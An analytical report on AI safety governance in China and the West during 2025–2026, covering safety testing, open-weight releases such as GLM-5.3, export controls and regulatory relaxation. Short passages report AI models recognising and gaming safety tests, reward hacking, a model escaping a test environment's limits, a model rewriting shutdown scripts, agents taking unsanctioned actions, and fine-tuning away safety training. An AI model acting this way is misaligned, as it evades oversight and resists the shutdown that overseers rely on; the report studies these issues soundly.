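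CAICT also found that Chinese tests generally focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions. It has since begun to close this gap with version 2.0 of its safety benchmark, released in February 2026, which covers deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI called the new version the most comprehensive overhaul so far. Because CAICT's tests are voluntary and mostly anonymous, the public may still learn little about individual models from the new benchmark.

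Models that recognise tests are a growing problem for all these testers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the laboratory Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. In one case, DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A good score from 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same score a year earlier.

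Much of this evidence comes from Concordia AI, which also helped write the risk framework, publishes the main English newsletter on the subject and was commissioned by DeepSeek. Its findings about DeepSeek are unflattering, so there is no obvious sign of bias, but a flaw in its methods could affect several of the results above. More tests by independent laboratories that name the companies would help.

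### Why companies do little

Graylin and colleagues reported from the World AI Conference in July 2026 that developers habitually treat safety as compliance. This is a reasonable response to their incentives, because developers can't launch a service that fails the filing test, but the filing rules don't require them to check whether a model could help make a pathogen.

Compliance is far from complete. *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) describes nationwide police inspections of registered AI models and services during 2026. More than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data, and more than 200 services had not implemented the national cybersecurity protection scheme. The police named no companies and did not say how many they had inspected, so the leading developers may have done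 much better than average.

Several Chinese developers told Graylin that the shortage of computing power caused by American chip restrictions harms safety, because laboratories with few resources cut corners on testing. Practitioners described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and engineers have to spend time adapting models to them. Thorough safety tests use the same chips and engineers, especially when an agent has to work through long tasks many times.

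The chip shortage probably limits how much Chinese companies test, but the lack of any requirement to publish results better explains why they publish so little. Publishing a result from a finished test takes almost no computing power. Elon Musk's xAI has some of the largest computing clusters in the world and still received an F from the Future of Life Institute. Developers who want more foreign chips also have an obvious interest in blaming the shortage.

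Money is another constraint. Chinese customers pay for AI-generated video, but text and general assistants bring in little revenue in China, according to Graylin and colleagues. Competition has also sharply reduced the number of developers. A company struggling to survive has little reason to pay for a safety team if customers don't ask for one. DeepSeek is somewhat of an exception because it is now partly state-owned and its investors expect government support.

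### Signs of change

ByteDance created a top-level department for AI data and safety in the summer of 2026. It has the same rank as Seed, which develops the company's models, and Douyin, its Chinese video app, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). The department's head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

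The department's rank matters because a safety team that reports directly to the company's leadership can more easily object to a launch. Its work is weaker evidence of concern about frontier risk. The department grew out of a data team from 2023, and its reported tasks are obtaining, generating and cleaning training data, setting standards for it and checking its quality. Better data can make a model safer, but none of these tasks involves testing for dangerous capabilities. The evidence would be much stronger if ByteDance published such tests for its next model.

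Other companies have taken more specific steps. In the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI reported that DeepSeek had adopted measures against reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and that Moonshot had limited the use of its Kimi model for cyberattacks. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages.

Chinese researchers are also publishing more on frontier safety. Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities, though, so the increase is weak evidence of what companies do. It does give developers more trained people they could hire and more methods they could use.

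The best counter-evidence so far is that DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment. The company had received an F four months earlier, and it paid for tests whose results it could not change. Its motive may have been partly commercial. "Systemic risk" is the EU's legal term for the large-scale dangers of general-purpose models, and the European AI Office had chosen Concordia AI and 19 other organisations for a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators.

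Chinese laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have more reason to satisfy foreign customers and regulators. That could push them to test for catastrophic risks, which Chinese rules don't require, as long as those customers and regulators keep asking for the results.

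## Open-weight release of China's strongest models

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of their strongest models. Anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and run the model independently, so many foreign users of Chinese AI never become customers of the developer. Open-weight release is the hardest case for the Chinese system, because filing, labelling and monitoring all depend on a company that runs a service, and a regulator can order that company to change the service or shut it down. A downloaded model runs without the company, and nobody can recall the copies.

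### Which duties survive a download

Chinese experts consider open release exempt from the country's AI rules. Most of the duties pass instead to any company that later uses the model to offer a service to the public in mainland China. Private users and services abroad are exempt.

| Duty | Developer runs a public service in China | Developer only publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and safety tests before launch | Applies | Lapses; a company that builds a public service on the model must file or register |
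| Filtering and monitoring what users type | Applies | Lapses; the developer cannot see what users type |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Applies | Passes to services that use the model; lapses for private use |
| Safety assessment after important updates | Applies | Passes to services; old copies stay in use unless people replace them |
| Response to incidents | Can suspend the service or retrain the model | Can publish a repaired version but not switch off old ones |
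| Protections for users of AI companions | Apply to companion services | Pass to companion services that use the model |
| Ethics review of research | Applies | Still applies |
| Export registration, since October 2026 | Not needed for use through an app or website | Applies to specified technologies |

Most of these developers also run a chatbot in China, so they have probably put a closely related model through the filing tests. The refusals a company trains into a model to pass those tests are part of the weights, so foreign users download them too. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese models come with some political discipline built in.

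Users can remove a model's safety training fairly easily. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training a model on a few harmful examples undid its safety training. Even harmless examples can weaken it by accident. A skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for people who couldn't have removed them themselves.

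Labels are even easier to avoid. Someone who runs a downloaded image model can make fake photographs without visible or hidden labels. China's ban on deleting labels doesn't help, because these images never had any.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Two releases by Z.ai in the summer of 2026 show how much the rules let developers decide. The company released GLM-5.2 and its weights on 16 June. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its hacking abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February.

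Z.ai was more careful with its next version, GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed more testing and stronger controls. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on hacking tasks, but its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says this ability developed faster than expected.

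Z.ai first let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. It then opened access more widely through its own servers, and published the full weights last, after finishing its safety evaluations. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the release of the weights to 25 August, three days ahead of schedule. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the US standards agency NIST gives the interval as two weeks, which may be a rounded figure. The weights came with an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them.

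Developers may release a model's weights after its launch for reasons other than safety. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day early. The delay for GLM-5.3 looks more like a safety measure because Z.ai gave a security reason and let outside specialists test the model first. In August, after Kimi K3's weights were public, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model had got around the limits of a test environment, according to The Straits Times.

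The two-week delay gave defenders time to repair some security flaws before attackers had GLM-5.3. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel. But many organisations take much longer than two weeks to install updates. The delay also did not make the model less capable, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the published weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic permanently restrict their models that are best at hacking, and organisations have to register to use them.

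In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 completed a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations in April. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in warnings about open models, but CAISI also placed GLM-5.3 only about four months behind the US frontier in hacking. These results come from isolated test environments, and a real attack also requires finding a target and avoiding detection.

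GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements came from later training. Even with GLM-5.3 held back, a skilled and well-funded team could therefore have started from the GLM-5.2 weights in June and tried to train similar abilities into them.

### Stricter thresholds for open weights

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a voluntary framework for such releases, the one by Tse and colleagues. It adapts the yellow and red lines that Concordia AI had developed with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many of the safeguards in that earlier framework assume that the developer can screen users, watch for abuse and withdraw a model. Tse and colleagues adjust the thresholds for open weights by considering four dimensions:

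- **Deployment environment** is where people run the model and who oversees them. A downloaded model might run in a hospital, a bank or a criminal's flat.
- **Threat source** is who or what could cause harm. Publishing weights exposes a model to everyone at once, from ordinary users to teams with as much money and skill as the developer.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model makes possible. For open weights, assessors should consider the most dangerous version that a well-resourced team could create through further training.
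- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example by repairing software quickly or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

A model crosses a threshold when its capability, its environment and the threats together create more risk than society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a well-prepared society and unacceptable elsewhere. This is a problem for open-weight releases, because a developer can't restrict them to well-prepared countries.

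The thresholds are stricter for open models than for closed ones because the developer loses most of its other defences by releasing the weights. If a closed model can help a biologist work with a dangerous virus, its provider can still screen users, block suspicious requests and close accounts. The publisher of an open model can't do any of this, so it has to treat a lower level of ability as dangerous.

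Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, a developer can publish the weights, as long as maliciously altered versions would also be acceptable. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages, and in the red zone it should suspend the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't take it back, so other companies and defenders have to limit the damage.

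The yellow zone is the least convincing part of the framework. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of structured access, but Z.ai released the model's weights without restrictions after two weeks. A staged release reduces risk only if something improves between stages, such as the number of repaired flaws, and the framework sets no test for how much improvement is enough. Z.ai also helped write the document that cites this release as an example.

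Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for open models that are well below the closed frontier, on the grounds that they add little danger. This comparison can understate the risk. Safeguards may prevent a criminal from using the stronger closed model, so a weaker model without safeguards could still help them. The British institute, AISI, warned in a July 2026 analysis that the hacking abilities of today's frontier models could become available without the same safeguards.

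Their preferred defence is to remove dangerous information from the training data, as TC260 had also proposed for information about weapons. They cite studies in which models trained this way resisted later tampering much better than models only taught to refuse. However, someone can still get around this defence by giving the model documents that contain the missing information.

The framework deliberately excludes the effect of open release on the risks of loss of control and wider harm to society. Tse and colleagues keep the existing red lines for loss of control, but they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk. Concordia AI's own assessment of a DeepSeek model gives some reason to doubt this. The model rewrote shutdown scripts far more often without guardrails, which anyone who downloads a model can omit. The framework also does not settle who is responsible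 when someone modifies a published model to cause harm.

### What Beijing has done

The Chinese government has so far encouraged open release. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) found that government support had played a substantial role in the growth of open models but might not last. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for encouraging open source and also warned about loss of control. Webster reads this as an unresolved tension, and concludes from the continued releases that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

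That month the commerce ministry discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, one option was to stop foreigners from downloading weights while still letting them use the models as a service. Cheung and Wang report that officials also suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

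Chinese scholars had already proposed ways to restrict only some models. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested a filing requirement for basic open-source technology, export controls with security assessments for frontier technology, and generally keeping core national security technology closed. Huang Li wants a list of models that developers may not publish, such as those that could help make biological weapons. Huang's proposal addresses catastrophic risk more directly than any current rule.

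On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's technology export list. It would add 23 AI technologies, including methods for training large models, agent systems and computing clusters. It would ban exports of technology that generates or alters malicious code, and restrict exports of AI that finds software vulnerabilities. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry wants to prevent attacks on important infrastructure and loss of control over technologies.

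The draft contains large exceptions for open models. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers and simplify licensing for new open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and APIs, which let other software send requests to the developer's servers. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day the draft came out.

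DeepSeek and MiniMax completed this registration within a week. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called it state approval, but ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that both companies already had users abroad. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers open release and foreign licensing for some recent and upcoming models. An AI start-up founder told the outlet that companies previously had to judge the limits themselves and often held back abroad to avoid risk. Clearer rules could therefore lead to more open releases, and Concordia AI headlined its analysis of the controls "not the end of open weight".

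Registration still requires a developer to approach a ministry before publishing certain weights, which the state had no way to ensure before. Officials could later use this step to delay the release of a dangerous model. For now there is no public sign that registration includes a test for dangerous capabilities. It is also unclear whether a general model that is good at finding vulnerabilities, such as GLM-5.3, would count as restricted technology. The draft doesn't name GLM-5.3, whose weights were already public by then.

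The controls also apply only to exports, which suggests they were meant to protect valuable technology from foreign rivals, though the entries on malicious code show that security was a motive too.

### A public good and a security gap

Beijing presents open models as a gift to developing countries. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin calls them a "digital public good" and expects countries that use them to accept Chinese technical standards. Open models also help China cope with its chip shortage, because developers around the world improve them and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to the published weights. Government offices, banks and the military can run an open model offline on secret data, without depending on a foreign supplier.

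Openness also has safety benefits. Outside researchers can examine a model directly instead of trusting the developer, which matters in China because companies disclose little. Defenders can adapt a model to their own systems. GLM-5.2, for example, is the Chinese model that helped Hugging Face investigate the July intrusion. Z.ai argued in its announcement of GLM-5.3 that an open world needs an "open shield".

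But attackers get the same tools. In August, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. A Lawfare article from July predicted that neither Washington nor Beijing would be happy once everyone had access to powerful hacking models. A senior Z.ai engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China with such a model. This is a fair point about lone amateurs, but a weaker one about criminal groups and foreign states, which can rent or buy the hardware.

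The gap is fairly small for content control. Webster argues that an AI-assisted campaign against the Party would still have to reach people through Chinese platforms, which require verified identities and which the authorities watch closely. Most Chinese users also rely on ordinary apps, which remain subject to the rules on labels and companions. For cyberattacks and weapons, the gap probably matters more than the rest of the system, because a single altered copy can do harm anywhere and the service rules cannot control it.

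Beijing may be counting on being slightly behind the United States. Several Chinese experts told Webster that American developers would probably run into new dangers first, which would give Chinese officials time to block a release. This would work only if the danger became obvious in the few months before a Chinese model caught up, and only for weights that nobody had published yet.

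## Western relaxation compared with China's path

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the United States, the European Union and Britain all dropped, postponed or narrowed some of their AI rules. They kept several safeguards for the most powerful models, and the United States and the EU also added new rules. The table shows the main steps up to early December 2026.

| | Relaxed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
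| United States, federal government | Revocation of the 2023 executive order on AI safety (January 2025); new name for the AI Safety Institute (June 2025); order against state AI laws (December 2025) | The institute's voluntary tests of new models | Voluntary government access before release (June 2026); export controls on Anthropic's strongest models (June 2026, for about three weeks); AI task force (October 2026) |
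| California | Veto of SB 1047, a strict safety bill (September 2024) | – | SB 53, a milder law on frontier models (September 2025) |
| European Union | Planned withdrawal of the AI liability directive (February 2025); delay of high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (Digital Omnibus, July 2026) | Duties for general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Ban on "nudification" apps (2 December 2026) |
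| Britain | New name and narrower focus for the AI Safety Institute (February 2025); no law on the most powerful models two years after the government promised one | The institute's tests of frontier models | No binding duty on developers to evaluate their models by July 2026 |

### Washington drops its rules, then restricts the strongest models

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. President Trump ended this requirement when he revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. His administration kept the government's AI testing institute under a new name. Developers can still volunteer their models for its tests, which focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

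The United States was also less visible in international work on AI safety. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second *International AI Safety Report* with advice from a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. The report lists China, Britain and the EU among the nominators, but not the United States.

The administration had less success against state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a planned moratorium on them. In December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those it considered burdensome. An industry executive quoted by CPO Magazine said this request had not become law. In June 2026, the law firm Jenner & Block still warned developers in *New AI Executive Order* that their risks from state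 law were high.

The most relevant state law for frontier risk is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This is ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

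Federal policy changed direction in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted because of the model's hacking abilities. Within a month, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful new models. Trump was due to sign an AI safety order in May but cancelled because he worried that it would hold back American companies in their race with China. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that this earlier version gave the government up to 90 days to review a model before release. The version he signed on 2 June allows 30 days.

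Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can give the government access before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can help the government choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and section 3 does not allow officials to use the order to create mandatory licences.

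Ten days later, the Commerce Department used an existing law to send Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department lifted the controls about three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to several conditions on security and cooperation with the government, the German broadcaster DW reported.

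OpenAI then released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request. By 8 July the administration had agreed to a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers can no longer treat such requests as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic, and that the rules in Biden's order were small compared with the new system. The think tank is a critic of Trump, but OpenAI's statements support its account of the GPT-5.6 launch. A CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), adds that officials had begun to decide which companies could use new models early. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases.

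The administration completed the voluntary framework in August and kept it secret. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework expressly does not restrict open models after release. A source told Axios that it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers don't care about. Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) in mid-October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers.

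China and the United States now both test some models before release. China's filing tests mostly check for forbidden or harmful content, while the American benchmark measures hacking ability. Filing is compulsory in China, whereas an American developer can refuse to cooperate but risks another letter from the Commerce Department.

Trump's public statements changed less steadily than the policy. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). A week later he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and then posted that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department) (Roytburg). But on 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence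 director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

The task force started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told laboratories to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). In early November, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later in Shenzhen, he again warned that regulation could hamper innovation. The next president could revoke the June order and dissolve the task force in a day, as Trump revoked Biden's order.

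### The EU delays some duties and keeps others

In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposal for an AI liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win damages in court. It had never become law, so the withdrawal didn't remove any existing rights.

The Digital Omnibus went further because it changed the AI Act itself. Companies were due to meet the first duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from 2 August 2026. The amendment took effect six days before that date. It moved the deadline to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude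 pictures of real people, and the ban covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The main duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, stayed in place. They are strictest for models with systemic risk, which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice details the risks, which include loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

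Schwab and colleagues point out that the code binds only the companies that sign it, and that the Omnibus deleted the Commission's power to extend it to all developers. The EU still has binding duties on catastrophic risk, which China lacks.

The relaxation mainly benefits the companies that make and use AI for hiring, lending and similar decisions, and does much less for those that build the most powerful models. Job applicants rejected by a faulty program will wait at least 16 months longer for the EU AI Act's protection.

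### Britain's missing law

Britain had no AI act to relax. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but ministers reportedly delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. Two years after Labour took office, Schwab and colleagues examined a sample of jurisdictions that included Britain and found that none outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

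In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and weapons. The change mostly affected other subjects, such as bias, and the institute continued its most important work. Its first report on trends in frontier AI, published in December 2025, brought together evaluations of more than 30 systems, according to the World Internet Conference. In July 2026 the institute disclosed 19 cases, from ten test runs, in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action.

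### Three explanations and their predictions

If competition has caused a global trend toward looser AI rules, governments that fear falling behind should be loosening theirs at roughly the same time, whatever their politics. China should be among them, since it is the main competitor, and the changes should be largest where rules slow developers down.

If a local political cycle were driving the changes in AI rules, they should follow elections or shifts in the leadership's mood, and places with different politics should move in different directions even when they face the same competitors. The next government could also reverse the changes.

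If governments respond to jumps in capability, they would tighten rules soon after a model gains a dangerous new ability. Countries where such models are built would act first, and their rules would mainly target that ability. This could explain why the relaxation stopped, but not why any government relaxed its rules in 2025.

### Relaxation with and without a change of government

The repeal of Biden's AI executive order is the clearest example of policy changing with the political cycle. Trump had campaigned on repealing the order and did so on his first day in office, when neither the technology nor the competition with China had suddenly changed.

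Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a Democrat, signed SB 53, an AI safety law, eight months after Trump revoked the federal order. Because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in the state, its lawmakers should have felt any competitive pressure to abandon safety rules more than most. The state and federal governments faced the same companies, technology and foreign rivals, so politics, rather than competition, is the most likely reason for the difference. Competition may still have influenced how strict the law was, since Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill a year earlier.

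The EU and Britain fit the cycle less well. Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay in November 2025. The European Parliament had moved to the right in the 2024 election, which may have helped the proposal pass. In Britain, the new government promised a stricter law but failed to deliver it.

Competition is the better explanation for both. The Commission presented the Omnibus as a way to simplify rules and help European companies compete, though technical standards for the high-risk duties were also late. But American officials had pressed the EU to soften its digital rules, and Britain wanted good relations with Washington, so some of the European relaxation may be an indirect effect of the American election.

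### China's own relaxations

China relaxed some of its plans too. It put off a general AI law while it tried to catch up with the United States, and it softened much of its companion rule between the draft and the final version. In November 2026 the NDRC promised lower compliance costs. All three steps are what one would expect from a government worried about competition.

However, none of these changes repealed a binding AI rule. China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025, and their companion rule took effect in July 2026, the same month the EU postponed its high-risk duties. Competition seems to have made new Chinese rules less costly for companies without stopping them.

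The American order of June 2026 followed a similar pattern. Worries about China delayed it and cut the review period by two thirds, but Trump still signed it. In both countries, competition better explains how demanding the rules are than whether the government tightens or loosens them.

### After Mythos

The capability explanation fits American policy from April 2026 onward well. Within two months of the Mythos announcement, the government had issued an order about hacking abilities. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, reads the order as an attempt to combine the administration's dislike of regulation with its recognition that it could not ignore serious national security risks.

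Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the possibility that the administration imposed the export controls more to punish Anthropic than to control a dangerous model. The two had been feuding since Anthropic insisted on limits to the military use of its models, and only Anthropic received the letter. But the June order applies to every developer, and two weeks after the letter OpenAI also had to limit a launch. The models' new abilities probably explain why the government acted, while the feud may explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request.

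China's first new documents came too soon to be a response. The CAC issued the companion rule three days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the opinions on agents a month later. Version 3.0 of the Framework and the draft export controls on AI that finds software vulnerabilities are more plausible responses, because both deal with the kinds of AI behaviour that alarmed Washington. But neither requires developers to test their models for dangerous abilities before using them in China.

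The EU's largest relaxation came more than three months after Mythos. The timing is only weak evidence against the capability explanation, because the Commission had proposed the change in November 2025 and the postponed duties have little to do with hacking. Neither the EU nor Britain added a binding duty for frontier developers after April 2026, though the EU already had duties that covered them. The response therefore came mainly from the governments of the two countries where companies build frontier models.

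New AI abilities don't always lead to new rules. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. The US federal government still continued to relax its rules that year. Mythos's hacking abilities may have had more effect because they threatened the government's own computers and officials could check them quickly, whereas nobody can safely demonstrate that a chatbot helps an amateur build a working biological weapon.

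The congressional elections on 3 November, held when many Americans distrusted AI, may also have contributed to the change in Trump's tone that autumn. They could explain why he announced a task force a month earlier, but they are a weak explanation for the order he had signed in June.

### Twenty middle powers

To find out whether relaxation was global, one has to look beyond the main rivals. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, India and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read the original laws, guidelines, strategies and draft bills. They recorded each provision on four subjects:

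- assessment of large-scale risks
- evaluation of models and checks on developers' claims
- bans on certain uses or abilities, and ways to detect violations
- reports of serious incidents

The researchers also recorded when a complete search found nothing, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the four subjects. But only 22% of all provisions were in binding law, and only the EU had binding, economy-wide rules on all four subjects. Japan and Kenya covered all four without any binding law. Chile and Nigeria had only proposals, and South Africa had nothing after it withdrew a draft policy in April 2026.

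Few of the rules applied to the companies that build models. Only the EU and South Korea had binding, economy-wide duties for developers to assess large-scale risks. Governments gave the task to a public authority in 46% of the provisions on risk assessment, and none of those provisions required the authority to do it before a model's release. Bans covered uses of AI nearly four times as often as the capabilities of AI systems. Almost all the bodies that evaluate models lacked the power to act on their findings, a weakness they share with China's testing institutions.

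Several other countries introduced AI rules between 2024 and 2026, which doesn't fit a worldwide retreat from regulation. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, even though the country had elected a new president the previous June and its government wants it to become a leading AI power. Australia adopted a binding standard for online services in 2024. Brazil set rules for its courts' use of AI in 2025 and for synthetic election material in 2026.

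A weaker version of the competition explanation could still be true. Most of these rules place little burden on model developers, so a government could adopt them without falling behind in a race. Countries without a frontier developer also have less to lose from strict rules, so they are poor evidence of how competition affects countries that have one.

The study compares the law as it stood in July 2026, so it can't show how much each country tightened or relaxed its rules. It also doesn't cover voluntary pledges, defence or what happens in practice. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they based their categories partly on the AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best.

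### Twenty-four countries, seen from Beijing

The World Internet Conference's assessment covers 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, France, Germany and Italy. The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, using public information up to 31 August 2026. They combined the answers into 22 indicators and placed each country in one of five tiers on every indicator. The top two tiers stand for "relatively stable arrangements". The table shows how often countries reached them in each of the six dimensions.

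| Dimension | Ratings in the top two tiers | Most common arrangement | Least common arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organization | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 countries) | Resources and capacity to carry out policy (7) |
| Monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Identifying risks (16) | Registers, audits and detection of anomalies (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Sharing warnings and holding joint exercises (7) |
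| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10) | Reports of incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Control over deployment (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Rules for agents' permissions (about a third) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

The 13 high-income countries were better prepared overall than the eight upper-middle-income countries, which include China, and the three poorer ones. Countries were least prepared in the areas that matter most for frontier risk. Only five could reliably restrict or control how companies deploy a dangerous model. Schwab and colleagues had also found that governments write general rules more readily than they require anyone to test or verify a model. The two teams worked independently and used different methods, which makes their shared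 finding more credible.

The assessment warrants some caution because of who produced it. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance was one of its two leaders, and all members of the writing group belonged to Chinese universities, Zeng's institute or the conference itself. The listed experts and contributors include staff from Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent.

Some of the criteria also suit China. Ministry rules count as AI legislation, which helps a country that has many such rules but no AI act. To reach the top tier for laws, a country needs, among other things, legal provisions on synthetic content and a penalty or ban on a specific AI product. The questions on deployment control also treat a filing requirement as evidence of preparedness, so the criteria partly mix content control with frontier safety. The researchers published no overall scores or rankings, so it is hard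 to judge how much these choices helped China.

It is less clear how American policy would fare under the criteria. The suspension of Anthropic's models could count in the United States' favour, because the researchers also looked for cases in which a regulator restricted a system. The August framework is harder to count, because the assessment relies on public documents and the White House did not publish it.

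Like the study of middle powers, the assessment doesn't show whether countries tightened or relaxed their rules. The conference plans to publish such reports every year, so the next one could show this if the researchers ask the same questions.

### Which explanation fits which country

In the United States, the political cycle best explains the relaxation of 2025, and the new abilities of Mythos and its successors best explain the restrictions of 2026. California's policy followed the state's own politics throughout. In the EU and Britain, competition and pressure from Washington explain more than changes of government.

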